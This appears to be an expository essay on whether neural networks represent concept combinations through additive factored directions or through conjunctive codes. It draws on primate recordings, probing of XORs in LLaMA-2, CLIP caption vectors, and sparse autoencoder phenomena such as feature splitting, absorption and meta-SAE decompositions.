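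Four images in two contexts give eight conditions, and there are 35 ways to divide these into two groups of four. Context, reward and correct action each define one of these divisions, but most of the 35 have no obvious meaning. The researchers recorded 1,378 neurons in the hippocampus and two prefrontal areas, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and the anterior cingulate cortex. For each division, they measured ordinary decoding accuracy, parallelism and cross-condition accuracy. They call the average decoding accuracy over all 35 divisions "shattering dimensionality". It is high when a linear readout can pick out arbitrary groups of conditions, as it can with a conjunctive code.

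Ordinary decoding accuracy did not reliably indicate the geometry. After an image appeared, a decoder could read the context from the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex with an accuracy of about 0.9, but its cross-condition accuracy was at chance. Before the image appeared, ordinary accuracy in the anterior cingulate was also about 0.9, but cross-condition accuracy was about 0.8. An area's code can also change within a trial, since context in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex passed the cross-condition test before the image appeared but not after.

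The recordings didn't fit a purely factored code either. Before the image appeared, context and reward passed the cross-condition test in all three areas, yet shattering dimensionality was between 0.70 and 0.75. To test whether a factored code could produce both results, Bernardi and colleagues simulated one by placing the eight conditions at the corners of a box and adjusting the lengths of its sides until the cross-condition scores matched the data. In every run, shattering dimensionality was lower in the simulation than in the recordings. So the neurons apparently used a mixed code, with reusable directions for context and reward as well as interaction terms. Bernardi and colleagues draw this kind of code as a distorted square, which corresponds to intermediate values of r in the worked example.

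They also compared correct trials with errors. On errors, cross-condition accuracy for context fell by 0.107 in the hippocampus and by 0.069 and 0.065 in the prefrontal areas. Ordinary decoding accuracy fell by 0.069 in the hippocampus and by almost as much as cross-condition accuracy in the prefrontal areas, 0.063 and 0.053. Only the decreases in cross-condition accuracy were statistically significant, but the uncertainty for ordinary accuracy was about three times as large. The results therefore don't clearly show that errors affect cross-condition accuracy more than ordinary accuracy, a difference that might suggest the monkeys depended on the factored part of the code.

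Bernardi and colleagues checked the tests on an artificial network with two hidden layers of 100 units, trained to classify handwritten digits from 1 to 8 as odd or even and as above 4 or not. Eight digits can be split into two equal groups in 35 ways. In the second hidden layer, a linear decoder could read all 35 splits almost perfectly, with a shattering dimensionality of 0.96, but only the two splits used in training passed the cross-condition and parallelism tests.

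A brain area's code can also become more factored with learning. In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, animals learned a task with two sets of coloured stimuli. Early in learning, a neuron's preference for one context in the first set did not predict its preference in the second (correlation −0.15). By the end, the correlation was 0.37, and a decoder trained on one set could identify the context in the other. The result can differ when a task depends on combinations. In the navigation task of *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons*, the rewarded direction was the exclusive-or of a remembered cue and a visible one. Some neurons in posterior cortex responded to only one type of trial, much like units for single coloured shapes.

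### Exclusive-ors in a language model

The exclusive-or test became controversial when researchers applied it to language models. In *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, Marks (2024) set out to disprove Rohin Shah's claim that models that linearly represent two features will often represent their exclusive-or as well, but the experiments supported the claim.

Marks used 1,500 statements about the locations of cities, such as "The city of Calgary is in Canada", and 1,500 negated versions. Half began with "Alice:" and half with "Bob:". The statements therefore varied in three features: whether the speaker was Alice, whether the statement contained "not", and whether it was true. Marks trained linear probes on the activations of LLaMA-2-13B, a language model with 5,120 dimensions per layer, at the full stop that ended each statement. The probes classified exclusive-ors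 of these features with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy on held-out statements, even the exclusive-or of "Alice" and "not", which there is no obvious reason for the model to compute.

This surprised Marks because of an argument equivalent to the r = 1 case of the worked example. If the directions for two features and their exclusive-or are equally strong, a probe trained to detect one feature while the other is held fixed should perform at chance when the other changes. In practice, probes often do better. Marks found that a truth probe trained on Alice's statements also worked on Bob's, but one trained on statements without "not" worked poorly on statements with it.

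A difference in the size of the interaction terms would explain the two results. Truth and speaker behave like the r = 0.2 row of the table, where the exclusive-or is readable but colour probes still generalise. Truth and negation behave more like the bottom rows. The exclusive-or probe gave similar results for both pairs, but the cross-condition test distinguished them. The principal components also suggest that the interaction between "Alice" and "not" was fairly weak. "Not" lay along the first component and "Alice" along the third, while their exclusive-or became visible only from about the sixth.

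In the replies, one commenter expected basic features to have larger variance than their exclusive-ors, either because the exclusive-ors are accidental or because they are less useful to the model. Marks agreed that such a difference would help but asked what would cause it. One hypothesis was that the model computes each feature slightly differently when the other is present. For example, if an attention head (a component that copies information between tokens) helps to write both features, the two may compete for its output, and the resulting distortion would be an interaction term that serves no purpose.

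A probe can also read an exclusive-or because the network has stored some other combination. Suppose a model has features for "first name is Michael", "last name is Jordan" and "is Michael Jordan", each equal to 0 or 1. Adding the first two and subtracting twice the third gives the exclusive-or (own arithmetic), so a probe could read it even though the model only computed the conjunction. Marks thought the most likely explanation was a version of this in which the probe combines weak signals from many features that happen to correlate with the conjunction.

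Chance seems a less likely explanation, because when Marks shuffled the model's weights, the probe for "Alice" exclusive-or "not" no longer beat 75%, the score a probe can get from a factored code. A critic in the replies objected that a shuffled network is a poor comparison because it lacks the general-purpose representations that training produces.

It is also unclear how general the finding is. One commenter tried a similar test on a different model, combining "Alice" with the sentiment of product reviews. Probes for the separate features were more than 90% accurate, but the exclusive-or probe reached only 75%. Others tested Pythia-70m, a very small language model, and beat 75% only in the last layer at one stage of training.

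No layer can make every exclusive-or readable. According to a proof in the replies, making all the exclusive-ors of n features readable, including those of three or more features, requires at least about 2^(n/2) dimensions. By my arithmetic, a layer with 5,120 dimensions could do this for at most 24 features. Being able to read the exclusive-ors of pairs of features is therefore not evidence that a model has a complete conjunctive code.

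### Captions for images

Trager and colleagues looked for additive structure in CLIP, a model that encodes images and captions as vectors and scores a match by their inner product. They took the vectors for captions such as "a blue bike" and "a red house" and averaged them over objects to get a vector for each colour, and over colours to get a vector for each object. They called these averages ideal words. Adding the ideal words for a colour and an object often approximated the real caption vector well. The ideal words were also useful for classifying images, retrieving them and removing unwanted associations. To classify an image by colour and object, one can score each colour and each object separately and add the scores, instead of comparing the image with every caption.

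A model can succeed at such tasks without a purely additive code, because the correct caption may still rank first when there is a moderate interaction term. Trager and colleagues also note that one of their examples, "green house", is an exception because it can mean a building for plants. They suggest giving such a phrase less weight when averaging, so that it doesn't distort the vector for green.

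They also explain what an additive code means for the model's predictions. In CLIP, as in Shai and colleagues' transformers, adding vectors corresponds to multiplying probabilities. If the image vectors span the whole space, caption vectors are additive exactly when the model's probabilities make colour and object independent given any image.

A picture of a red car beside a blue house breaks this condition, because "red car" and "blue house" are correct captions but "red house" and "blue car" are not. An additive code can't score both correct captions above both wrong ones, because this is another crossing pattern (own derivation). To solve this binding problem within a single caption vector, the code would need an interaction term.

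Trager and colleagues describe weaker conditions under which some additive structure may still arise. For example, the colours might rank in the same order of probability for a given image whichever object the caption names, even if the exact probabilities differ. A model can therefore have a good additive approximation even if its factors are not strictly independent.

### Newer language models and the choice of factors

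Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, adapted the monkeys' task to text. A language model saw one of four nonsense words, answered "left" or "right", and learned whether it had earned $25, $5 or nothing. The correct answer for all four words reversed at unannounced points. In some sessions, after a single error, a model could answer correctly on words it hadn't yet seen under the new rule. Accuracy on the trial after the error was about 80% in these sessions, compared with over 90% for people who made the same inference.

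The behavioural comparison included proprietary models, but the geometric analysis used open-weight models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 series, whose activations are accessible. In sessions where inference succeeded, the models represented the hidden context more abstractly, meaning that its direction was more consistent across the other conditions. This geometry appeared mainly in the middle and higher layers, while lower layers already encoded which word the model had seen.

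Training on sequences from the task raised parallelism by about 33% and cross-condition accuracy by about 13%. These are relative increases, so they don't show how close the code came to being additive. When Zeng and Wang instead trained the higher layers towards this geometry, inference became 2.7 times as common. This suggests that the geometry helps produce inference, though such training can also change other things in the network.

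This task also shows why the choice of factors matters. Because every answer reverses with the context, the correct answer is the exclusive-or of the context and the word's group (own derivation). The answer is therefore the interaction term if the experimenter takes context and word group as the factors, and word group is the interaction term if the factors are context and answer. A network with separate directions for only context and answer would look purely factored when analyzed by context and answer. When the same network is analyzed by context and word group, half its variance would be interaction and the context steps for the two word groups would have a cosine of 0, assuming that both directions are equally strong.

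Testing all 35 divisions of the eight conditions, as Bernardi and colleagues did, makes the result depend less on the experimenter's choices, but the experimenter still chooses the conditions. If the network also distinguishes objects by size or texture and these don't vary in the test, none of the 35 divisions will reveal that.

A high parallelism score can also be about a different pair of factors than the one being studied. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) gave a language model different numbers of examples before measuring its vectors for a set of concepts. The differences between these vectors had very similar directions to those measured after 120 examples, with a parallelism score of 0.84 after one example and 0.97 after 24. The two factors here are the concept and its context. The result shows that the relations between concepts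 are stable across contexts, but it wouldn't show whether a vector for "red square" consisted of a red part and a square part.

Low parallelism is also ambiguous, since it need not mean that a network has separate directions for combinations of concepts. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) simulated a three-level hierarchy of 84 concepts in two 512-dimensional spaces. Each sample was a weighted sum of concept vectors, with no interaction terms. Even so, parallelism between samples fell as the vectors of parent and child concepts became correlated, and was highest when they were at right angles.

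Discovering the factors from the activations would be better. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test for whether a multidimensional representation breaks down into simpler ones. In this test, a representation is separable if some rotation splits it into two statistically independent parts, such as the latitude and longitude of places. It is a mixture if it splits into parts that are never active together, such as separate directions for breeds of dog. When all fifteen coloured shapes are equally common, a factored code is separable into colour and shape, while a conjunctive code is a mixture of fifteen directions (own derivation).

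Engels and colleagues score how far each condition holds. For separability, they try many rotations and find the lowest mutual information between the two parts, which measures in bits how much one part reveals about the other. For the days of the week in GPT-2, which form a circle, the lowest value was 0.95 bits, so no rotation gave independent parts. They score two-dimensional projections, but even the simplest conjunctive code for coloured shapes needs three dimensions.

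The separability test doesn't require the experimenter to name the factors, but its result depends on how often they occur together. If most of the red objects in the data are squares, colour and shape are not independent, and a purely factored code would fail the test. The additive decomposition avoids this problem by giving every combination equal weight, but it requires the experimenter to specify the combinations in advance.

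## What dictionaries trained on language models contain

The geometric tests compare inputs chosen by an experimenter, who usually has to name the factors in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't need named factors, so researchers can train one on ordinary text. But they can't check its latents against the language model's true features, because nobody knows what those are. Instead, they look at how the latents change as the dictionary grows, and test whether they can rebuild one latent's direction from those of others.

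### "The" in mathematics and "the" in physics

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on the 512 neurons of a one-layer transformer. They found that larger dictionaries had several narrower latents in place of a broad one, and called this feature splitting. The smallest dictionary had one latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. A dictionary with 4,096 latents had three. One fired mostly on letters, one on digits, and one on strings that decode to readable text.

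Many other splits paired a token with a context. Small dictionaries tended to have latents for a token or for a type of text, while larger ones had latents for a token in a type of text. One dictionary had more than a hundred latents that responded mainly to "the", each in a different context. Like a single feature for "red square", each of these latents combines two factors, in this case the token and the subject matter.

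The narrower latents also raised the probability of different words. For the latent for "the" in mathematical prose, these included "denominator", "remainder" and "theorem". In a larger dictionary, a latent for "the" in machine learning text raised the probability of "dataset" and "classifier", and one for "the" in text on gravitation and field theory raised that of "gauge" and "Lagrangian".

Bricken and colleagues conjecture that a dictionary of unlimited size would return an ideal set of "true features". Many of these would lie close together because they have similar effects on the model's prediction of the next token, and a small dictionary would cover each cluster with a single, less specific latent. On this reading, the broad latents are summaries and the narrow ones are closer to what the model represents. The conjecture would also explain why small dictionaries had latents that fired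 on every instance of one token, such as a "P" at the start of a word. Such a latent would have no obvious purpose, because the model could make predictions from a single token without using the neurons the dictionary was trained on. In larger dictionaries, the "P" latent split into many latents for "P" in different contexts.

Till gives the opposite reading in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*. Suppose the model has separate features for "the", mathematical prose, physics writing, topology and abstract algebra. A narrow SAE has room for the most common combinations, such as "the" in mathematical prose. A wider one can add "the" in topology and "the" in abstract algebra. These latents are similar because they share the direction for "the". If they cover all the contexts in which "the" occurs, the SAE no longer needs a latent for "the" alone. The latents keep getting more specific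 as the SAE widens, even though the model itself has few features.

Both readings predict clusters of similar latents that become more specific as the dictionary grows. Bricken and colleagues found that latents at one size could both split and merge to form those at the next, rather than only branching like a tree, which fits Till's reading better. If each broad latent only summarised its own cluster, one would expect mostly splitting. A latent for "the" in physics, by contrast, would naturally come from two broader latents, one for the token and one for the subject (own inference).

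They also trained a second transformer from a different random start and compared the two dictionaries. The median correlation between a latent and its closest match was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons, so the latents aren't accidents of one training run. But this result favours neither reading. Both transformers learned from the same text and both SAEs had the same sparsity penalty, so latents for common combinations would recur too.

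### Why the model might store the combination itself

Bricken and colleagues, using Olah's terms, acknowledged that a local code is sparser than a compositional one and that their L1 penalty might be pushing the dictionary towards a local code. They still thought the model itself probably used a local code to some extent, because such a code allows sharper predictions.

Their argument depends on how the neurons affect the output. In a one-layer model, the neurons' contributions add up to a score for every possible next token, and the model turns these scores into probabilities. If "the" and physics had separate features, each token's score would be the sum of one number for how well it follows "the" and another for how well it fits physics. Moving from "a" to "the" would then change the odds of "Lagrangian" against "particle" by the same factor in physics as in any other subject (own derivation).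 Where real text doesn't follow this pattern, a direction for "the" in physics can correct the prediction.

The words that a latent favours don't show whether the model represents a token and its context as one feature or two. "Dataset" and "classifier" would score highly even if the model added two features, one for "a noun comes next" and one for machine learning. Better evidence would be a latent for the combination whose effects on the scores differ from the sum of the separate effects of the token and the context.

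Where the SAE reads the network also matters. The current token and the attention layer can influence the scores without passing through the neurons. Those routes could carry the separate effects of "the" and physics, while the neurons supply what the sum of those effects misses (own inference). A dictionary trained on these neurons might therefore contain more genuine combinations than one trained on the residual stream, which carries the contributions of the token, the attention layer and the neurons together.

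### Comparing dictionaries of different sizes

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents on the residual stream of GPT-2. They compared the SAEs by "stitching", which means inserting a latent from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measuring the change in reconstruction error. If the error falls, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked, and they call it novel. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already represented that information and the reconstruction now includes it twice. They call these reconstruction latents and use them to replace their counterparts in the smaller SAE instead of adding them.

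Testing every possible swap would take too long, so latents were sorted by cosine similarity. For GPT-2, a latent counted as novel if its similarity to every latent in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7. When the dictionary grew from 768 to 1,536 latents, 657 of the larger dictionary's latents were novel. One of these fired on the phrase "make sure". When it was active, the smaller SAE's error was 0.59 higher than usual, while the larger SAE's error was only 0.29 higher. Adding all the novel latents to the smaller SAE reduced its error by almost 10%. Larger dictionaries therefore find features that smaller ones miss, so combinations of features can't account for all of their growth.

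The reconstruction latents behaved more as Till would expect. Swapping them in almost always lowered L0, and some of them resembled several latents of the smaller SAE at once. Across the larger SAEs, L0 stayed between 42 and 44 as the dictionary grew from 6,144 to 98,304 latents, while the error fell from 1.63 to 1.14. The stitching experiments suggest that L0 stayed nearly constant because adding novel latents raised it and swapping in reconstruction latents lowered it.

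The sorting rule may miss some combinations. An equal sum of two perpendicular latents has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each, just above the threshold, but an equal sum of three has a similarity of only 0.58 with each and would count as novel although it adds nothing new (own arithmetic). The fall in error shows that the novel latents added information as a group, but some of them may be combinations of three or more parts.

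When Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of the same size, 94% of latents had a counterpart above the threshold, so random variation between training runs doesn't explain the differences between sizes. They repeated the stitching on two SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and again found both kinds of latent, though with a threshold of 0.4.

### Breaking latents into parts

If a latent is a combination, its dictionary direction should be a sum of more basic directions. Leask and colleagues looked for these basic directions with a meta-SAE, a second SAE trained on the dictionary vectors of the first instead of on the network's activations. The first SAE had 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE had 2,304, called meta-latents, and used about four of them to rebuild each dictionary vector.

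| Latent | Its meta-latents |
|---|---|
| Albert Einstein | German; science; fame; astronomy and space; electricity; an initial capital E |
| Rugby | Ireland; sports leagues; sporting activities; an initial R |
| Android operating system | operating systems; mobile phones; cities in California |

To check whether such decompositions made sense, the researchers gave a language model the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick the right latent out of five. It succeeded 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. When the researchers replaced each meta-latent's direction with its nearest match from such an SAE and retrained the encoder, the reconstruction was only slightly worse. So latents in a large dictionary look like sums of latents in a small one, as Till's reading predicts.

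The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the dictionary vectors, far more than expected by chance. The best four of 2,304 random directions would explain only about 5% of a random vector in GPT-2's 768 dimensions (own estimate). The meta-SAE may have been too small to capture the remaining 45%, or that remainder may be specific to each latent.

The Einstein example suggests that at least some of it does. "Scientist", "German" and "famous" apply equally to Max Planck, and the remaining parts in the table are loose associations. If the model can tell the two physicists apart, something in its activations must be specific to Einstein. A vector made of shared parts plus a part of its own is a factored code with a large interaction term, like the fruit example in *HiPACE*. A list of meta-latents shows only the shared parts.

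Even a perfect decomposition would show only that the latent's direction is a sum, which could come about in several ways. The network may add separate vectors for the token and the subject, which the sparsity penalty may then merge into one latent. Or the network may compute "the" in physics as a unit and give it a direction close to those for "the" in other subjects, because all of them predict nouns. Bricken and colleagues thought similar effects like this were the main reason related latents cluster. A meta-SAE would find a shared "the" part in both cases, but in the second, that part would describe what the directions have in common, and the network might have no separate feature for it.

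This also limits Till's proposed test of whether the direction for "the" in mathematical prose is roughly a linear combination of the directions for "the" and for mathematical prose. If such tests consistently succeeded, Till would conclude that feature splitting is an artefact of SAEs. That result would rule out a code with unrelated directions for each combination, but not a network that detects the combinations separately and gives them overlapping directions, so one also needs to know whether the network uses the parts.

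### Absorption in a spelling task

*A is for Absorption* gives one example in which the network does use a part. Chanin and colleagues studied which letter a word begins with, a property easy to label. They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts such as "dog has the first letter:" and examined its activations at the word. They used published SAEs for this model, with roughly 16,000 and 65,000 latents, and trained a linear probe for each letter as a comparison.

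One SAE had a latent that appeared to mean "starts with S". It fired on most such words but not on "short", although a probe for words starting with S detected the S and the model could spell the word. A latent specific to "short" fired instead. Its direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the value for the "starts with S" latent. But it fired about five times as strongly as that latent, so it added a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

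Chanin and colleagues then switched off the "short" latent, which had by far the largest effect on the model's choice of letter. The effect was no longer significant when they removed the probe direction from the latent's vector before switching it off. The rest of the model was therefore using the spelling information in this shared direction. Here the sparse dictionary had merged a reusable feature into a more specific latent.

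The example also shows that a decomposition could easily miss an important part. A cosine similarity of 0.12 means the "starts with S" direction accounts for only 1.4% of the squared length of the "short" latent's vector (own arithmetic). A meta-SAE trained to explain variance gains little by using one of about four meta-latents for that 1.4%, even though it was the part that mattered for spelling.

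Chanin and colleagues estimated how common absorption is by counting words on which the probe was right, none of the main latents for the letter fired, and one other latent that pointed slightly along the probe direction had a dominant effect. Absorption by this measure was more frequent in wider and sparser SAEs. They also found it in SAEs, including TopK SAEs, that they trained on two other small models. The measure is conservative because it ignores cases where the main latent fires weakly or several latents share the absorbed direction. It also doesn't work in the model's later layers, where attention has already copied the spelling information to another position.

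Chanin and colleagues distinguish absorption from less troublesome splits. In one SAE, words starting with L had one latent for capitals and another for lower case, and the two together still identified every such word. After absorption, the exceptions are scattered over latents for individual words, so the main latent for words starting with S looks reliable until someone happens to test "short".

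### Splits that are not combinations

Latents can also split when there is no second factor to combine with. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) studied how GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". The correct answer is "Mary", the name that isn't repeated. These sentences vary in three known ways: the name that is the answer, the repeated name, and which of the two comes first.

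The order of the names has only two values, so two latents should be enough, but in one attention head the SAEs consistently used ten or more. Each latent fired on a small group of sentences with the same order, and the groups hardly overlapped. Nobody could see what the sentences within a group had in common. Makelov and colleagues call this over-splitting. Similar latents appeared with different random seeds and different training data more often than chance would predict, so overfitting can't fully explain them.

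The effect also appeared in artificial data that formed two round clouds of points. With suitable random starting values, an SAE with many latents had a lower loss than an ideal one with one latent per cloud. Such solutions exist at every strength of the L1 penalty, even with unlimited data. The extra latents don't stand for hidden combinations, because a round cloud has no factors. When a latent splits in a language model, the pieces may therefore be finer features, combinations, or arbitrary portions of the variation around a single value.

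SAEs missed features in the same attention head, as Till had feared they might. The head represents both the answer and the repeated name, and the model uses both. At the best settings, the SAEs had a reasonably accurate latent for 85% of the names as answers but for only 10% of them as repeated names. The answer vectors were slightly longer, and when Makelov and colleagues shortened them, the SAEs found more of the repeated names. Vector length therefore seems to have played a part, whereas Till's argument is that features disappear because they are rare.

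### Adding adjectives to a noun

Bolik and colleagues found that adjectives switch off 20–60% of a noun's latents, which is another possible sign of latents for combinations. They placed 200 nouns, each with five compatible adjectives, in sentences such as "This is a yellow shovel" and recorded the latents at the noun. Some of the shovel latents may have been replaced by a latent for yellow shovels.

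A high loss rate doesn't prove that this replacement happened, because the model's own representation of the shovel may also change, for instance by dropping associations that fit only an unspecified shovel. To investigate the cause, Bolik and colleagues examined each lost latent's input before the ReLU. They take a value near zero to mean that the latent's direction is only weakly present, and a strongly negative value to mean that something is suppressing it. Absorption doesn't fit neatly into either group, because in Chanin and colleagues' proof a fully absorbed latent has an input of exactly zero although its feature is present at full strength (own derivation).

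The sets of active latents were also no better than the model's raw activations at sorting words into human categories such as birds. This is evidence against reading the latents as a list of human concepts. It is weaker evidence on whether the model's code is factored or conjunctive, since a model could build its representations from reusable parts that don't match people's categories.

### Penalties against overlapping latents

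If sparsity causes the combinations, a different training objective might prevent them. Till's proposed penalty on overlap between dictionary vectors didn't help in the experiment with two colours and two shapes. It has a better chance in language models, since latents for "the" in different subjects overlap, while "the" and the subjects might be nearly perpendicular. One commenter reported that the latents of an existing GPT-2 SAE were much closer to their nearest neighbours than random vectors would be.

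Another reader tried the penalty on a one-layer model, using an SAE with 8,192 latents. The reconstruction score fell from 0.846 to 0.828, and L0 rose from about 17 to about 18. Till had argued that a penalty that contradicted the model's true geometry would make reconstruction substantially worse, so the small drop was encouraging. But Till also expected the new dictionary to contain features that the old one had missed, and the trial didn't test this because it didn't compare the latents' meanings. It shows only that an SAE can reconstruct this model's activations about as well with less overlap.

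*MetaSAEs* addresses the same problem by penalising latents that a second dictionary can decompose. Any such penalty acts on the dictionary's geometry, whatever the reason for it. If the model really computes "the" in physics as a unit and gives it a direction near those for "the" in other subjects, the penalty discourages a correct latent (own inference). Combinations would then be missing because of the new training objective, and their presence in other dictionaries may likewise be due to the old one.

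In a nested, or Matryoshka, dictionary, the first few latents (the inner dictionary) must reconstruct the activations on their own, and the full dictionary must also reconstruct them. Suppose the inner dictionary has eight latents for the fifteen coloured shapes. That is too few for the fifteen combinations but exactly enough for the five colours and three shapes. These latents must stay on for the inner reconstruction, so adding a red-square latent in the outer dictionary would not make the code sparser (own derivation). This argument depends on the size of the inner dictionary. One with only four latents couldn't hold all eight factors and would probably mix them, as narrow SAEs do in *Feature Hedging*.

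### Dictionaries built from labels

When the factors are known, one can build a factored dictionary directly. Makelov and colleagues did this for the sentences about Mary and John, using the same averaging that gives Trager and colleagues' ideal words. Their dictionary describes each activation as the mean plus three vectors, one each for the answer, the repeated name and their order.

They used the labelled dictionary as a standard for judging SAEs. To change the model's answer from John to Mary with this dictionary, one removes the vector for John and adds the vector for Mary. They allowed the same number of changes with an SAE, removing one latent and adding another, then checked whether the model's prediction matched the one it would make with the activation from a sentence about Mary. Standard SAEs with an L1 penalty did much worse than the labelled dictionary, but TopK SAEs came close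 to it.

This test would be misleading for a dictionary of combinations. Makelov and colleagues point out that an SAE with a latent for every combination of the three properties could represent each sentence with one latent. Exchanging that latent would make any edit work, but only by replacing the whole activation. They therefore also measured how much of the reconstruction each edit removed. Covering every combination would have taken about 100,000 latents, far more than any of their SAEs had.

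The TopK SAEs had another advantage because each used exactly three latents per activation, the same as the number of properties. At that setting, an SAE gains no sparsity by merging properties (my inference). In ordinary text, nobody knows how many factors are active, and the number presumably varies by token.

SAEs trained on general text did less well. In another test, a small model read stories about a child who loved one kind of animal and one sport, ending with "really loved both". Replacing the animal's labelled vector made the model favour the new animal over the other five in 73% of cases, compared with 77% when the researchers copied in the activation from a story about that animal. The model still ranked the correct sport first in 83% of cases, down from 86%. This is close to changing a shape's colour but not the shape itself. But swapping two, four, six or eight latents of TopK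 SAEs, trained on the model's general training text, didn't achieve the full effect. The activations evidently contained reusable vectors for animals, but the dictionaries hadn't isolated them in a few latents.

### Products of latents

A standard SAE can only add dictionary vectors, so it needs a separate latent for any combination with an interaction term. Two newer designs build combinations into the architecture.

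KronSAE, from *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), has two groups of parent units. Each latent has one parent from each group and fires only when both are active. If the parents have activations p and q, the latent's activation is √(pq). For coloured shapes, one group could detect the five colours and the other the three shapes, so eight parents would control fifteen latents. A red square would activate a single latent, which keeps the sparsity penalty low, and that latent would still share a parent with the latents for other red objects.

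KronSAE therefore keeps combinations in the dictionary. Each of the fifteen latents has its own vector, which could be the sum of a colour part and a shape part or something unrelated. But the parents arrange the vectors in a table of colours and shapes, so one could apply the additive decomposition to them and measure the interaction term without first labelling the factors (own suggestion). This would work only if training had assigned colours to one group and shapes to the other, which isn't guaranteed.

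*PolySAE* (2026) takes the opposite approach. Its encoder is that of a standard SAE, but when two latents are active together, its decoder can add a further vector. For a red square, the reconstruction is in effect

x̂ = z(red)·d(red) + z(square)·d(square) + z(red)·z(square)·w

where z is a latent's activation, d is its dictionary vector, and w is an interaction vector for the pair. There are similar terms for three latents at once. A separate w for every pair would be impractical, since 16,384 latents form about 134 million pairs (own arithmetic). *PolySAE* therefore computes the interactions from a small number of weighted sums of the latents, which restricts the patterns of interaction it can represent.

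With this decoder, eight latents can reconstruct all fifteen coloured shapes even if the network has interaction terms, provided the decoder's restricted form can express them. The SAE then no longer needs a red-square latent to avoid reconstruction error, but it may still learn one because the ordinary sparsity penalty favours combinations. If the two factor vectors and the interaction vector are perpendicular and each have length 1, a red-square latent has an L1 of √3, or about 1.73, compared with 2 for separate latents, and an L0 of 1 instead of 2 (own arithmetic).

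## Evidence from how later layers use the representation

A dictionary may have a latent for red squares because the network treats red squares as a unit, or only because the sparsity penalty favours combinations. In early 2025, researchers working on decomposing networks' weights argued that you can't tell which from the activations of a single layer. In their view, colour and shape are the network's own features if later layers read them separately.

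### Two networks with the same activations

These researchers distinguish features of the activations from features of the model. Features of the activations give the simplest description of the data in one layer, for example the one that takes the fewest bits. Features of the model are the variables its computations use. One way to look for them is to graph the whole computation, with a node for each feature and a line wherever one feature affects another, and choose the features that make the graph simplest.

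Two small networks show the difference (own construction). Both have a layer in which the activation for a red square is v(red) + v(square), and the same goes for blue squares, red circles and blue circles. The four factor vectors are perpendicular and have length 1. In the first network, the next layer has a neuron for each factor value, and the neuron for red simply takes the inner product of the activation x with v(red). In the second network, the next layer has a neuron for each combination. Its red-square neuron computes

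ReLU(2·v(red)·x + 2·v(square)·x − 3)

which is 1 for a red square and 0 for the other three objects.

The four activation vectors are the same in both networks, so a method that uses only these vectors must return the same features for both, and those features will be wrong for one of them. An SAE with four latents returns the combinations because they are sparser, and the combinations happen to be right for the second network. A method designed to favor products of factors would be right for the first.

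Activations can also contain patterns that no part of the network uses. Suppose every input is a pair of numbers that lies on a complicated curve, but the network computes its answer as if the two numbers were unrelated. The curve will appear in the activations only because it is in the data, and someone who studies them may wrongly think the network has learned it.

### Objections from additive structure and from steering

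Critics replied that the factors can be found without looking at later layers, since four vectors built from two colours and two shapes have a regular arrangement, which the geometric tests detect. The response was that a structure can be present in the activations without the network using it.

Additive structure is stronger evidence about later layers when training created it than when it came from the input format (own inference). If colour and shape reach a network on separate input units, even an untrained linear layer will add a colour vector to a shape vector. But in Shai and colleagues' experiments, each combination arrived as an arbitrary token number, so training had to create the shared vectors. It probably would not have done so if the rest of the network had no use for them.

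Another objection was that researchers already have causal tests. They can steer a network by adding a direction to its activations, or ablate a direction by removing it, and then see how the output changes. These tests work well for finding patterns that don't affect the output, such as the curve, but are less useful for choosing between "red" and "red square". If one adds v(red) + v(square) to an empty activation in the first network, the later neurons respond as they would to a red square. The red-square latent therefore passes the steering test in a network that has no red-square feature (own derivation). A participant in the discussion raised the related problem that nobody knows in advance what the ideal effect of steering would be. A direction close to a true feature may be hard to tell from the feature itself.

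Some critics accepted the examples but thought the conclusion too strong. They argued that a layer's activations seem a good place to start, since they contain everything the rest of the network needs from that layer. The reply was that the same is true of the individual neurons, which nobody considers a satisfactory list of features. A dictionary is also unsatisfactory if one has to consult later layers to assemble the real features from its entries.

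### Recovering "red" from its combinations

One critic argued that a dictionary of combinations loses very little. The only red things in the example are squares and circles, so one can work out how red affects later layers from the effects of the "red square" and "red circle" latents. On this view, choosing between the descriptions is mostly a matter of convenience, and knowing which human concepts a network represents would already be a great advance.

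We can check this with the two small networks. The table shows how much a later neuron's value falls when we remove a combination latent from the input that activates it (own calculations).

| Latent removed | Neuron that reads red | Neuron that fires only for red squares |
|---|---|---|
| Red square | 1 | 1 |
| Red circle | 1 | 0 |
| Blue square | 0 | 0 |
| Blue circle | 0 | 0 |
| Average for red minus average for blue | 1 | 0.5 |

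The critic is right about the neuron that responds to red. Both red latents have the same effect on it, so their average accurately measures the effect of red. But a dictionary of combinations makes the description longer than necessary. If objects had four factors with ten values each, this neuron would have one connection in a factored dictionary and 1,000 in a dictionary of combinations.

For the neuron that fires only for red squares, making a square red raises the neuron's value by 1, but making a circle red doesn't change it, so the average effect of 0.5 is wrong for both shapes. Adding separate effects for colour and shape would predict 0.75 for a red square and 0.25 for a red circle, when the actual values are 1 and 0. The dictionary of combinations describes this neuron better, because it needs only a single connection, from "red square" to the neuron. A factored dictionary is awkward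 here because removing either "red" or "square" from a red square lowers the neuron's value by 1, so the two effects add up to 2 even though the value was only 1.

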